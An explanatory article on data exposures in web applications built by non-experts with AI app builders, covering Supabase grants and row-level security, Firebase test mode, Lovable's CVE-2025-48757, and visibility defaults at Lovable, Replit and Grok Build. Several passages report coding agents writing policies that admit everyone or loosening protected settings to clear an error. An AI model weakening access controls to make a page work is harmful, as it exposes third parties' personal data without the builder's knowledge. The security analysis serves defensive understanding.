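# Insecure platform defaults and applications built with AI by people without security training

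## Who the new builders are, what they build on, and what a default is

Since 2025, people who cannot program have been able to describe a web application to an AI system and have a working version on the public internet the same day. Many of these applications store other people's names, messages and phone numbers, and some let anyone read that data. Who can fix the problem depends on whether the cause is a platform setting that is open by default, code that an AI model wrote, or a step the builder did not know to take.

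The practice is usually called vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code with little or no review. According to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term for a way of working in which developers "forget that the code even exists", and had "throwaway weekend projects" in mind. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) distinguishes it from ordinary AI-assisted programming. A programmer who uses AI to complete code still designs the application and reviews the result, whereas a vibe coder states the goal and leaves most other decisions to the AI, including who can access which data. Because nobody is reading the code, an access check that the AI leaves out can go unnoticed.

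AI app builders, such as Lovable, Bolt, Replit and Base44, generate an application from a description and usually host it too. By the platforms' own account, weekend projects are no longer the typical use. *A first look at the build economy* (2026), from Lovable, one of the larger platforms, draws on usage data and a user survey. It reports that 80% of the people building there describe their roles as non-technical, and nearly two-thirds come from industries other than technology, including education, finance and healthcare. They build customer databases, HR platforms and online shops, all of which hold personal data by design, and eight in ten intend to make money from what they build. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that sales and human resources employees at larger firms now ship applications that used to need experienced engineers.

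A non-expert builder is someone who publishes software without the training to judge whether it is secure. Many people with technical jobs fit that description, so a non-technical job is only a rough proxy for it. The research literature does not establish how many non-expert builders there are. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review that drew on 144 sources for this question, found that 78% of them describe vibe coding for novices or non-programmers and 53% for experts, but these percentages show how often sources discuss each group, not how many builders belong to it. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey, found that non-developers differ from experienced programmers mainly in valuing the access that vibe coding gives them. Both groups also want benefits such as speed and less effort.

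### One site, from description to launch

Suppose a private maths tutor with thirty pupils is tired of arranging lessons by text message. She opens an AI app builder and asks for a site where parents can book a lesson, leave a phone number and say what their child is struggling with. She does not mention security, because it does not occur to her.

The app builder sends her request to a model, the trained system that writes the code, as part of a much longer message. The app builder's harness, the software that gives the model tools, standing instructions and checks, adds its instructions and a starter project to her two sentences. Often another company supplies the model, as Anthropic supplies Claude models to Lovable. The model and harness together make up a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps and may also deploy it.

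The agent writes the pages parents will see and a command that creates a table called "bookings". The harness runs that command on a hosted backend, a service such as Supabase or Google's Firebase that supplies the database, login system and file storage. In many such applications, the parent's browser then sends requests directly to the backend, without passing through a server run by the tutor that could check who is making them. The browser identifies the site with a public key, which anyone can find in the page and which does not protect data by itself. Rules inside the database, known as grants and row-level security, have to protect the data.

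She presses "publish", and a web host puts the pages at a public address. By nine o'clock the link is in the parents' group chat. Over the term the table fills with names, phone numbers and notes such as "dyslexic, panics in exams".

The parents and children whose data the site holds chose none of these companies and probably could not name one. The tutor might be able to name one, since a single brand can cover an app builder, a web host, another firm's model and another firm's database. Lovable, for example, sells a built-in backend, Lovable Cloud, which it advertises as having no external dashboards or configuration screens. Sacra's *Supabase Becomes Default AI Backend* lists Lovable, Bolt and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex among the tools whose applications often get their database, login and storage from Supabase. Responsibility remains divided even under a single brand, and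 Lovable tells its customers that its security certifications cover the platform but not the applications they build on it.

### How much of this there is

In November 2025 Lovable had nearly 8 million users, who were making 100,000 new products a day (Çıtak, 2025, *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round*). The user figure is now a year old, but the building rate has risen since. Verna (2026), who is responsible for Lovable's growth, gives 1.2 million new projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, and more than a billion visits a month to applications made there (*How did Lovable grow so fast?*). Anthropic's customer page for Lovable lists over 200,000 projects a day. All of these figures come from companies, which have an interest in reporting large numbers.

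A project also has to be deployed before it becomes a live site. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reports more than 60 million projects since November 2024, an unknown number of which were quickly abandoned. The best available indication of the live share comes from Deng and colleagues, who collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. Of the 8,695 that were web applications, 984 (11.32%) had a publicly accessible deployment. At Lovable's current rate, that share would mean roughly 135,000 new public applications a week. However, the sample contains only public code repositories with proper documentation and at least 500 lines of code, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

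Supabase's database figures show the same growth. The company was launching over one million databases a week by October 2026, according to *Supabase is acquiring Turso* by its chief executive, Copplestone (2026). People often repeat that AI agents create 60% of them, but sources word the claim differently. In June, Copplestone wrote that "some sort of AI tool" had launched over 60% of new databases, as *Supabase doubles valuation to $10B in 8 months* (2026) reports. The company's press release, *Announcing Multigres to scale Postgres for the largest workloads on the planet*, says agents deploy "the majority of databases on our platform", which could mean every database Supabase holds. Knight's December report returns to the narrower version, about 60% of the databases created. It is safer to read the figure as a share of new databases only, which doesn't show what share of existing databases,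 or of the personal data in them, AI tools account for.

Even the narrower figure is uncertain, because Copplestone has also said that it is hard to define exactly what to attribute to AI. He said that databases launched or developed by hand are "converging on zero", which Arkolith's *Supabase Says AI Tools Push It Past 1M Databases a Week* treats as describing a trend rather than a measured share. Many of the new databases will never hold anyone's data. Harold Giménez, Supabase's vice president of product and technology, told Knight's outlet that agents start quick, disposable workloads and may abandon them.

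### Four kinds of default

A default is the setting or behaviour that applies when nobody chooses another. A product is secure by default when its maker ships it with protections on, and they stay on unless someone deliberately loosens them. The tutor chose very few of her site's settings or behaviours, so almost all of them were defaults, which came from four places.

The hosted backend has settings for new projects, such as whether a browser can reach a newly created table at all. The company documents these settings and can change them for every new customer on the same day, though existing databases may keep the old value.

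The app builder supplies the template code each project starts from and the settings that determine whether a new project or a published site is open to everyone. Lovable began starting all new projects on a web framework called TanStack Start in May 2026. Its security team later found a vulnerability in that framework, reported it to the maintainers, and put firewall rules in front of the applications it hosts while a fix was being prepared. The owners of those applications had not picked the framework, so they got both the vulnerability and the protection by default.

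The model default is what a model writes when the request doesn't specify something, for example whether it adds an access check without being asked. It is a tendency, with no switch to set it and no page of documentation. It can differ between models and between two runs of the same model, so the only way to learn it is to make the same request many times and count how often each result occurs. It can also change without the builder doing anything. Lovable announced several new Claude models during 2026, so if the same tutor asked for a second site in the same words, a different model might write it.

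The harness also has standing instructions, which are sent to the model with every request. Rodrigues's *AI Agents Know About Supabase. They Don't Always Use It Right* describes a set that Supabase publishes for agents. It includes a security checklist, along with advice to consult current documentation before building and to avoid connecting to a database that is already in live use. Such instructions make a safe result more likely but don't guarantee it, because a model can fail to follow them. A closed setting in the backend stays in effect until someone changes it, regardless of what the model has read.

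### When the agent chooses the settings

It used to be fairly clear whether a problem came from the platform's default or from the model, because a person kept or changed the settings and the code was separate. An agent now handles both. It may pick the backend, create the table, write the access rule and publish the site before the tutor has seen any of the work. If the rule lets everyone in, the result looks like a default to her because, as far as she can tell, nobody chose it, but the agent replaced the database's default with a valid instruction.

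The two also shape each other. Models learn how to set up a database partly from documentation and example code, so a model can keep using a platform's old default after the platform has changed it. Rodrigues says agents should check the documentation first because Supabase's configuration changes frequently. Backend companies also influence the harness when they write instructions for agents, since those instructions become part of someone else's product. This makes the word "deliberately" in the definition of secure by default harder to apply. It is hard to say who made the decision when an agent loosens a protected setting to clear an error message and the tutor sees only that her page now works.

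Giménez said Supabase wants agents to finish their work without human intervention, and he raised the problem of how to secure everything "if there's no human looking at this".

### Exposure, breach, misconfiguration, flaw

An exposure is data that strangers could read, while a breach is data that someone unauthorised is known to have read or taken. Deng and colleagues found that a live healthcare provider's platform, built by vibe coding, had left a large volume of customer information open. This is an exposure, and calling it a breach would require evidence of an intruder. Researchers can find exposures by looking from outside, but breaches usually come to light only if somebody kept access records or the data turns up elsewhere, so the number of known breaches is a minimum.

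A misconfiguration is a wrong setting around code that works as written, while a flaw in code is an error in the program itself. Deng and colleagues also found an application that let an attacker run commands on its server and take full control of the backend, which no database setting would have prevented. Other cases fit both categories. CVE-2025-48757, the best-known public record about Lovable, concerns access rules in the databases behind generated sites that were too weak to keep out visitors who had not logged in. Those rules configure the database, but they are also lines of code, and in a generated site an agent may well have written them. The broader term, broken access control, covers any failure to check whether a user may see or do something, and it applies to both misconfigurations and flaws in code.

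### A question that evidence can answer

Blame is hard to measure, but researchers can measure how the outcome changes when the request stays the same and only the default, or only the model, is different. A researcher can give the tutor's two sentences to the same agent with an open backend and then a closed one, then keep the backend fixed and swap the model, and count how many of the resulting sites leak. Sometimes a platform changes a setting on a known date while builders carry on as before, which allows a rougher version of the same comparison. To test the builder's part, the researcher varies the request instead.

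For the tutor's site, in its simplest form, there are four possible results:

| | Model adds no access rule | Model adds a correct access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Backend open by default | Strangers can read the bookings | Site works, bookings protected |
| Backend closed by default | Bookings protected, but the page shows an error | Site works, bookings protected |

Strangers can read the bookings in only one of the four cells, and changing either the default or the model moves the site out of that cell. Each change could therefore be credited with preventing all of the harm, and their shares need not add up to 100%. In the cell with the error message, the tutor will report that her page is broken and ask for a fix. The agent can repair it with a rule that admits only the right people or with one that admits everyone. A test that stops at the first version of the site would count the closed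 default as a success in both cases.

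## How an open database default exposes an application

When a parent checks which lesson times are free, the code in the tutor's page requests only the data the page needs from the hosted backend. But anyone using the page can change that request to ask for the whole table, so a limit that exists only in the page's code doesn't protect the data.

In the older design, the site's owner runs a server between the browser and the database. The server identifies the user and fetches only the data that user may see. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, compared this to delivering people's mail to their houses instead of letting them into the post office and trying to stop them from taking someone else's. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the security firm SentinelOne, told him that best practice is not to give users direct access to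 the database. Stamos said developers can connect users directly and securely, but "the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low".

The direct design still has advantages for someone like the tutor, who doesn't have to write, run or pay for a server. Rules inside the database also apply to requests that come through other tools, whereas a server checks only the requests that pass through it. A server is not an easy alternative either. Stamos recalled that at Facebook, where he was chief security officer, working out who could see what used more computing power than anything else. But when the database's rules are the only protection, one wrong rule can expose a table.

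### Why the public key is no secret

Supabase's *API keys* compares a project's data to a building. The public key hangs on the front door and opens only the lobby, while a separate secret key opens every room and belongs on a server. An application can't hide its public key, because every visitor's browser needs it.

The key identifies the application, not the person using it. Someone who logs in gets a separate token, and Supabase uses the key and the token together to give each request a role in the database. Visitors have the role "anon" before they log in and "authenticated" afterward. A request that carries only the secret key has a third role, which skips row-level security.

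A parent who hasn't logged in and a stranger have the same key and the same role, so the database cannot distinguish their requests. The stranger can therefore read anything the tutor's page can show that parent before login.

### Two checks inside the database

Once a request has a role, PostgreSQL, the database software that Supabase runs, makes two checks. The first is whether the role has a grant, which is permission to perform a particular operation on a table, such as reading or deleting rows. Without the grant, the request fails. The second check, row-level security, determines which rows the operation can reach.

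Row-level security is off by default. While it is off, anyone with a grant on the table can reach every row in it, according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*. Once it is on, no row is reachable until a policy allows access to it.

A policy works like a condition that the database adds to every query. The owner-only policy in Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares `auth.uid()`, the ID of the account making the request, with `user_id`, the ID stored in the row. When a logged-in parent requests all the bookings, the database returns only those where the two IDs match, which are that parent's own. A visitor who hasn't logged in has no ID. In SQL, the language of database commands, a missing value never equals anything, so that visitor gets no rows.

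PostgreSQL leaves row-level security off by default, which does little harm on an ordinary server because web visitors have no grants on a new table. Supabase uses PostgREST to answer browser requests, and PostgREST's *Database Authorization* instructs developers to grant web users each privilege they need.

Under Supabase's original settings, every new table in the main area of the database came with grants that let all visitors, logged in or not, read, add, change and delete rows. Supabase left the second check, row-level security, for someone to switch on. Announcing a move away from this default, Supabase (2026) explained that when the company launched, a person reviewed each new table and switched on row-level security. The automatic grants saved that person a step, but agents now create many tables that nobody reviews.

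### One table in five states

Suppose the tutor's table holds thirty bookings, one per family, and parents log in before they book. Each row contains the parent's account ID, name and phone number, the lesson time, and the note about the child. A stranger requests the whole table without logging in.

| State of the table | What the stranger receives | What a logged-in parent receives | Where the state comes from |
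|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | An error, "permission denied" | The same error | Supabase's newer default, or SQL that removes the automatic grant |
| Grant, row-level security off | All thirty rows, with the power to change or delete them | The same | Supabase's automatic grant, plus agent SQL that creates the table and adds no protection |
| Grant, row-level security on, no policy | An empty list | An empty list | The dashboard's default, or agent SQL that switches row-level security on and stops there |
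| Grant, row-level security on, permissive policy | All thirty rows | All thirty rows | A policy the agent wrote, on top of the grant |
| Grant, row-level security on, owner-only policy | An empty list | That parent's own booking | A policy the agent wrote, on top of the grant |

The stranger gets the whole table in two of the five states. When row-level security is off, the platform and the agent cause the leak together. The agent's command may be just `create table bookings` and a list of columns. This is correct SQL, and on an ordinary PostgreSQL server visitors would have no access to the new table. On Supabase the table leaks because the platform automatically grants them access.

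With a permissive policy, more of the cause lies in what the agent wrote. The agent turned on the protection but then added the rule `using (true)`, which every row meets. Withholding grants by default would probably not have prevented this, because an agent that writes such a rule to make a page work would presumably also write the grant.

A stranger reading the table can't tell whether nobody wrote an access rule or somebody wrote one that admits everyone, because both return the same rows. Finding out usually requires access to the database's settings, which limits what an outside scan can establish about the cause of an exposure.

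The closed states also look different to the person trying to get the site working. A missing grant produces an error that includes the exact command to fix it, such as one that lets "anon" read the table. Supabase added this hint so that an agent can correct itself. The company tells developers to add the grant, row-level security and policies together, but the hint includes only the grant. If an agent runs that command on a table with row-level security off, strangers can read all thirty bookings.

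When a table has row-level security enabled but no policy, reading it returns no rows and no error, so the tutor would see an empty calendar. Supabase's *RLS Enabled No Policy* explains that the platform's automatic checker lists this state, though only at the "info" level. The tutor would have to know that the checker exists to find the listing.

### How a reasonable rule gives away too much

A rule that gives everyone access is sometimes right. Supabase uses `using (true)` in its own example of an announcements feed that anyone may read. Parents similarly want to see which times are taken on the tutor's page before they log in. An agent could make this possible by letting everyone read the bookings table, and the page would look exactly as the tutor wanted.

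Row-level security controls access to whole rows, so anyone who can read the lesson time on Tuesday can also read the phone number and "dyslexic, panics in exams" in the same row, even though the page never displays them. For tables of this kind, Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* recommends keeping sensitive and non-sensitive data in separate tables with separate policies. PostgreSQL can also restrict a grant to particular columns. Both remedies require someone to notice that the table holds more information than the page displays.

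The owner-only policy also hides every booking from the tutor, because she made none of them. She asks for a fix, and the agent adds a second policy called "Tutor can view all bookings". The table is still safe if that policy checks for her account. But if its condition is `using (true)`, the table is open again, whatever the policy is called, because PostgreSQL by default lets a user read a row if any one policy allows it. The owner-only policy is still there but no longer limits who can read the table.

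(PostgreSQL's manual uses "permissive" for any policy that combines with others in this way, including strict ones. Here the word means a policy that lets everyone through.)

A view can expose data even when the policy on the underlying table is correct. A view is a saved query that behaves like a table, such as a list of next week's lessons. On Supabase, views ignore the row-level security of the tables beneath them unless their creator adds a setting. An agent that builds a view for the tutor's weekly summary could therefore expose rows that the policy on the bookings table protects.

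### Why the dashboard and SQL gave different results

Supabase's dashboard switches on row-level security when someone creates the bookings table by filling in its form. Someone who creates the table with a SQL command has to switch it on explicitly, according to Supabase's *Securing your API*. This is because the command goes to PostgreSQL as written, and PostgreSQL leaves row-level security off by default.

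On a project with the automatic grants, a stranger who queries the table created in the dashboard therefore gets an empty list, while a stranger who queries the table created with SQL gets every row. The two tables can have identical columns, and the tutor's finished page may not show how its table was created.

Agents generally use SQL. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build complete web applications, the agents have eleven Supabase tools. One runs SQL and another applies a migration, a recorded SQL change to the database's structure. None fills in the dashboard's form. One tool retrieves security notices, including those about missing policies, but it helps only if the agent calls it and acts on the result.

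The safer default therefore protected people who worked by hand in the dashboard but not non-expert builders whose agents wrote the SQL, even though those builders were less likely to notice the difference.

The same command can also have different results in two projects. Supabase says that the default grants depend on a project's creation date and settings. Its documentation still lists the automatic grants for existing projects.

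### Firebase's test mode

Google's Firebase let beginners start with an open database years before AI app builders existed. Browsers and phone apps can query its Firestore database directly, and a set of security rules controls what they can reach. Someone creating a database chooses between two starting sets of rules. Locked mode blocks every request from a browser or phone with the condition `if false`. Test mode uses `if true`, which lets anyone read and overwrite the data.

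Google Cloud's *Create a Firestore database by using a web or mobile client library* tells people starting with a web, Apple or Android application to select test mode, and warns them never to use that rule in production. Test mode is not strictly a default, since a database created in Google's console denies access to everyone at first, according to Google Cloud's *Fix insecure rules*. But a beginner who follows the first guide ends up with an open database without making any decision about security.

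Unlike Supabase's automatic grants, test mode expires. Kodeco's *Cloud Firestore on Android* (2021), a programming course, warned students that the rules allowed any access for up to 30 days and were far too loose for a real application. After that, the database refuses all requests from browsers and phones, which limits the exposure to a month unless someone renews test mode. To the builder, however, these refusals look like a fault.

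In the forum post *You chose to start developing in Test Mode*, a user of FlutterFlow, a tool for making applications with little or no code, asked what to do about an email from Google. The user had followed FlutterFlow's tutorials, and Google was now warning that the database was "completely open to the Internet" and would start refusing requests in three days unless the user wrote strong security rules. Either a correct rule or another rule that let everyone in would have kept the application running.

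Google also warns against a rule that checks only whether a visitor has logged in. Supabase policies can have the same weakness. If anyone can register on the tutor's site, a stranger can create an account and read all thirty bookings.

### The discovery behind CVE-2025-48757

On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer was looking at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. He worked in developer relations at Replit, a competitor of Lovable. His *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* describes how an altered request returned the site's whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. Palmer first thought the problem was the visible Supabase key, then realised that Supabase intends this key to be public and that the table had no row-level security.

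Palmer reported this on X. By his account, Lovable denied there was an issue, then deleted its replies and the site, and later restored the site with a $2 fee.

The next day he and a colleague, Kody Low, examined 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. They obtained the list from the showcase's own database, which also lacked row-level security. Their script visited each project's home page and tested whether the endpoints, the addresses from which the page fetched data, would return more than the page had requested. It found 303 inadequately protected endpoints across 170 projects (10.3% of those examined). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services, which a stranger could have used at the owner's expense.

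The true share of Lovable sites that were leaking could be higher or lower than 10.3%. The script looked only at home pages and never logged in, so it would have missed open tables elsewhere on a site. But Palmer's statement doesn't mention checking whether each table was supposed to be private, and some may have held data that the owner meant to publish. The sites also came from a showcase of selected projects, not a random sample.

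Not all of the 303 endpoints were tables. Three of the six anonymised examples that Palmer published are functions, which are small programs on the backend, and their names suggest that they return access keys or tokens. Row-level security does not apply to functions, so a different check must have been missing from those three.

The scan also does not show how much of the problem came from the default. Palmer and Low told Lovable that they had found projects with row-level security missing or set incorrectly, but they gave no separate counts. Wiz, a security company that later worked with Lovable on advice for builders, also saw both faults in vibe-coded applications. Missing row-level security is consistent with Supabase's open default and SQL that did not enable it, while incorrect rules had to be written by a person or an agent.

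### From the first email to the public record

Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March, and the company confirmed receipt three days later. On 14 April another engineer posted on X that he had "hacked" several sites from Lovable's recommendation page. Albergotti reported that the engineer took 47 minutes to find home addresses, personal debt amounts, keys and users' prompts. Palmer wrote to Lovable again the same day and gave the company 45 days before publication.

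Lovable released a security scan ten days later, which Palmer criticised for checking only whether a policy existed and not whether it was correct.

On 24 May Palmer tested Linkable again. The site now kept its data in a different table, which appeared to restrict logged-in users, but anyone could still read everything in it without logging in, and could also write to it. Palmer added a record marked "paid" without paying, which bypassed the site's payment system. According to him, a Lovable employee actively maintained the site.

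He published his findings on 29 May, and the flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757. GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reproduces the full record. MITRE, which issued the record, scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". An attacker could exploit it over the internet without an account and without tricking anyone into clicking. The score rates the effect on confidentiality as high and on data integrity as low. It measures how dangerous the flaw is on an affected site, so it doesn't add to the scan's evidence about how many sites were affected.

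MITRE's record of the flaw covers Lovable up to 15 April 2025. Palmer listed all versions as affected and none as fixed, and warned that projects created after that date might have it too.

### Lovable's objection

The record is tagged "disputed". Lovable's stated reason is that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". That reason concerns who had the duty to protect the data, not whether strangers could read the tables.

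There is a reasonable case for holding customers responsible for the faulty rules. At the time, Lovable helped customers connect to Supabase but did not build the databases itself, and the rules were in the customers' own projects. A new version of Lovable would not by itself have closed a table on a site that was already live, and the remedies in Palmer's advisory are steps for customers to take in their databases. Customers also know which data should be public, while a platform can only guess. It might treat a column of phone numbers as private, for example, when the numbers are meant to be public because they belong to a directory of local plumbers.

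Albergotti added that online services have historically been responsible for their own security, not the makers of the tools they use. He thought a company like Lovable could fairly tell customers that it cannot be responsible for securing what they build.

In April, Lovable wrote on X that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", and that it would help "even if you don't know anything about security". In the same thread, it suggested a human security review for sensitive data. Albergotti considered this contradiction a worse mistake than the flaw. A customer who believed their site was already secure had little reason to pay for a review.

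Most customers also lack the skills to do the work that the objection assigns to them. For a simple table in which each user manages one row, Supabase recommends removing the automatic grants and restoring only the necessary ones. The developer then writes a separate policy for each of four operations, and the sample test file for that table contains fourteen checks. The tutor cannot do this and would not know that it needed doing. Lovable's own showcase and a site that one of its employees maintained had the same kind of fault, so the customers' failures are hard to attribute to individual carelessness.

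Customers also need to know about a problem before they can act on it. Lovable had Palmer's report by 24 March. He published more than two months later because, he said, the company had not meaningfully fixed the problem or notified users.

Both companies had a commercial interest in the argument. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said novices could not be expected to audit "low-level security configs". Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, accused Replit of copying Lovable and then attacking it. Palmer's job is a reason to read his interpretation with care, but not to dismiss his finding, because an engineer with no stated connection to Replit found similar exposures. Lovable conceded, "We're not yet where we want to be in terms of security".

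The objection is convincing for decisions that only a builder can make, such as whether a list of names should be public. It is much weaker when nobody made such a decision and the customer had no chance to learn that the table was open until someone else read it. Existing customers had to close their own tables or let someone do it for them, but Lovable could have told them which tables to check. Unlike its customers, Lovable could also have changed what its agent wrote for the next customer.

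## Applications and keys made public by hosting and build settings

A host's settings control who can open a site's pages, and the build settings affect whether the database's administrator key ends up in them. Correct database rules cannot protect information contained in the pages, and they do not restrict anyone who has the key.

The tutor needs a public site so that parents can find it. A ward manager who builds a staff rota the same way needs a site that only colleagues can open. If the host publishes the rota at a public address, a stranger can read it by visiting the page, without altering any request.

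### The project and the published site

A Lovable project contains the code and the builder's chat with the AI, while visitors see the published site. According to Lovable's *Control project access*, publishing the site does not give anyone access to the project or its code.

Lovable restricted public access to projects in stages. Before 6 November 2025, projects on free plans were public by default, and only paying customers could change a project's visibility. Since then, new projects on every plan have been visible only within the builder's workspace by default, and every customer can change the visibility of older ones. Lovable moved its remaining workspaces to the same default by December, and on 22 April 2026 it stopped letting anyone create public projects.

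Outsiders cannot see a new Lovable site until the builder publishes it, but published sites are still open by default to anyone with the link. Lovable now lets builders on every plan limit visitors to people they invite. However, Lovable's undated help article *How do project visibility and website access work together?* mentions a restriction on visitors only for Business and Enterprise plans, and advises builders who want a private site to add a login page. On a cheaper plan with only that option, the ward manager would have depended on the AI to write the login page's checks correctly.

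Only people the builder invites can see a Replit project, but publishing it as public lets anyone with the address see the published version, according to Replit's *Project Visibility*. Netlify, a web host, now offers private projects and lets a team set its own default. Users with its Internal Builder role cannot publish to production and therefore cannot make a project public.

### What RedAccess found through search engines

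In May 2026 the Israeli security company RedAccess reported on applications made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. All four hosted customers' applications on the platforms' own domains by default. RedAccess found thousands of open applications by searching Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms, according to PPC Land's (2026) account of WIRED's report on the research.

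This method misses applications that search engines have not indexed and those on customers' own domains, where RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, expected to find thousands more. It also favours applications whose text matches the extra search terms. The results therefore can't show what share of all applications leak.

RedAccess counted 380,000 publicly accessible assets, including applications and other material. News outlets disagree about the roughly 5,000 that concerned the company most. Axios reports in *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* that these contain sensitive corporate data. WIRED reports that more than 5,000 applications had virtually no access control, and that nearly 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data.

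Axios and WIRED are probably describing the same group of applications. RedAccess is unlikely to have selected them only for lacking a login, because 380,000 public assets would surely include far more than 5,000 ordinary pages without one. It may have picked out applications that looked like internal business tools, which Axios described by their apparent content and WIRED by their lack of protection.

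The figure of nearly 2,000 is the better one for exposed data, though PPC Land describes it in one passage as the number of applications that appeared to expose private data and in another as the number that RedAccess reviewed closely. Futurism's *Open Door Policy*, which also recounts the WIRED report, supports the first reading because it says 40% of the 5,000 applications exposed sensitive data.

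Much less of this has been independently confirmed. Axios verified several exposed applications, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with a British cabinet supplier's full customer service conversations. WIRED found some still online but could not be certain the data was real. Joel Margolis, a security researcher, warned that such data may be placeholder or test content. RedAccess said it had contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen applications and that they had confirmed the exposure.

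### The companies' replies

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that "public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior" and that users can change the setting with a single click. Lovable said it gives builders the tools to build securely, but that an application's configuration "is ultimately the creator's responsibility". Wix, which owns Base44, called public access a user's configuration choice and said disabling the access controls takes deliberate action. It told Axios that the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public. Netlify did not respond to either outlet.

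The companies also objected to how RedAccess had informed them. Lovable and Wix said it had left out the addresses they needed to investigate, and Masad complained that RedAccess gave only 24 hours' notice before going to the press. Wix added that anyone could easily fabricate an application that seemed to hold real data. In response, RedAccess showed WIRED anonymised messages in which Base44 users thanked its researchers for alerting them.

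The companies are right that an open application is not a fault in itself, since the tutor's site would be useless if only invited people could visit. But none of the companies denied that the applications were open, and their replies don't establish that the owners meant them to be. According to Axios, the researchers said that some of the tools made applications public unless users changed a setting. Axios doesn't name those tools, but Lovable's documentation describes this default for published sites. Wix's reply implies that Base44 applications are protected unless a user turns the protection off. The single click that Masad mentioned helps only builders who know that their site is open and that it shouldn't be.

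### The option Grok selected in advance

Six months later, the security firm Claroc studied the publishing screen of Grok Build, the app builder in the Grok chatbot. The screen offers "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Grok Build* that "Anyone with the link" was already selected in Claroc's paid account. When Claroc tried the same thing in ChatGPT, "Only me" was selected.

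A stranger may be able to find a Grok application shared with "anyone with the link" without being sent the link, although its builder may assume that only people who receive the link will have it. Each published application gets its own name under grok.me, and a visitor's browser has to look up that name in the internet's directory, the Domain Name System (DNS). Some services collect records of these lookups, known as passive DNS, and the application's name may appear in them once someone has opened it.

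Claroc found 43,601 names and tried nearly all of them. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that 35,578 (94.7%) of the 37,571 applications still online opened without a login. Most were harmless games, calculators and landing pages, whose owners may well have wanted them public. From a sample, Claroc estimated that 650 to 800 of the open applications, or about 2%, held private data. One contained a list of more than 3,500 hospital employees, and another contained an intensive care patient's clinical briefing.

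Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026) reports that SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, disputed any suggestion that the tool published applications automatically. SpaceXSI replied that applications stay private until their creators publish them, which takes several steps. Claroc agreed that publishing is deliberate but objected that a creator can complete those steps and still leave the widest audience selected. Both accounts can be true, because a creator can choose to publish an application without choosing who will see it.

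SpaceXSI also said that its employees' accounts start with "Only you", so it apparently considered a closed default suitable for its own staff. Yet Claroc found 24 open applications made by employees of SpaceXSI and the social network X, including a sales map covering 594 accounts. Those employees may have changed the setting, used other accounts or published before the closed default existed. If they changed the setting, a closed default would not have prevented the exposures.

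Claroc also found a flaw in the generated code, separate from the visibility setting. It built a customer list for an invented sales team of four and asked Grok for a team login. The login Grok wrote added anyone with a Google account to the team before checking whether that person was a member, so a stranger could read, change and delete the records. Claroc demonstrated this only in its own test application, which doesn't show how common the flaw is.

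Claroc sells security services for applications built with AI. Cornelißen notes that Claroc's report ends by advertising these services but also discloses its method. Claroc first contacted SpaceXSI on 8 November and published two days later. SpaceXSI took down the 24 staff applications, but by 12 November there was no confirmation that it had changed the default for customers or secured the other open applications. When a researcher described a similar passive DNS problem in Meta's Muse in October, the Muse team immediately disabled sharing, according to a post reproduced by Popular AI.

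### Lovable's public projects and chats

On 20 April 2026 the X user @weezerOSINT reported being able to read other people's Lovable projects from a free account. According to Sifted, the user had downloaded the source code of one customer's site and read a chat history that included names, email addresses and dates of birth. *Lovable BOLA Exposure, What to Rotate Before You Wait for a Bulletin* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the user also showed access to a live application's admin panel, which returned database credentials and real people's personal data.

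Lovable (2026) replied on X that it "did not suffer a data breach". It admitted that it had explained badly what "public" meant. It said that outsiders could no longer see chats on public projects, and that the code of those projects was intentionally visible.

Later that day, Lovable gave a fuller account. The Stack reports that in February, while reworking its permissions, the company had accidentally made the chats on public projects readable again. They stayed readable until Lovable reversed the change. In its first statement, the company had blamed unclear documentation and had not mentioned this error. CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility* reproduces both statements.

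Lovable also said that users had always been able to make projects private. Techzine notes that not everyone had this option in the past, and Lovable's documentation confirms that free users did not have it before November 2025.

Someone had already reported the problem in early March through HackerOne, a service that passes researchers' reports to companies. According to Lovable, reviewers did not escalate the report because they thought the visibility was intended. So the unclear meaning of "public" also misled the reviewers.

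It is less clear whether the problem also affected projects not marked public. The X user compared two projects by the same developer. Lovable's system refused access to the one created in April 2026 but returned the full code of an older one, which the user took as proof that Lovable had fixed only new projects. The older project may still have been public, since Lovable's new default applied only to new projects and owners had to change existing ones themselves. The user also claimed that marking a project private made no difference, but NewMaxx treats that as unconfirmed. Testing an older project whose owner had made it private would settle the question.

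Whether there was a breach depends partly on the same point. The user read other people's data, but according to Lovable, anyone was allowed to read the code of a public project. The customers whose names and dates of birth were in the chat had not agreed to make that information public.

Lovable stopped letting users create public projects two days later. An owner who wants to let strangers copy a project now has to turn on a separate option, public remixing.

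### How a key gets into the published pages

NewMaxx advised owners of older Lovable projects to replace every key in their code and to search their chats for keys they had pasted there. Keys in a private project can still become public, because the published site can contain them.

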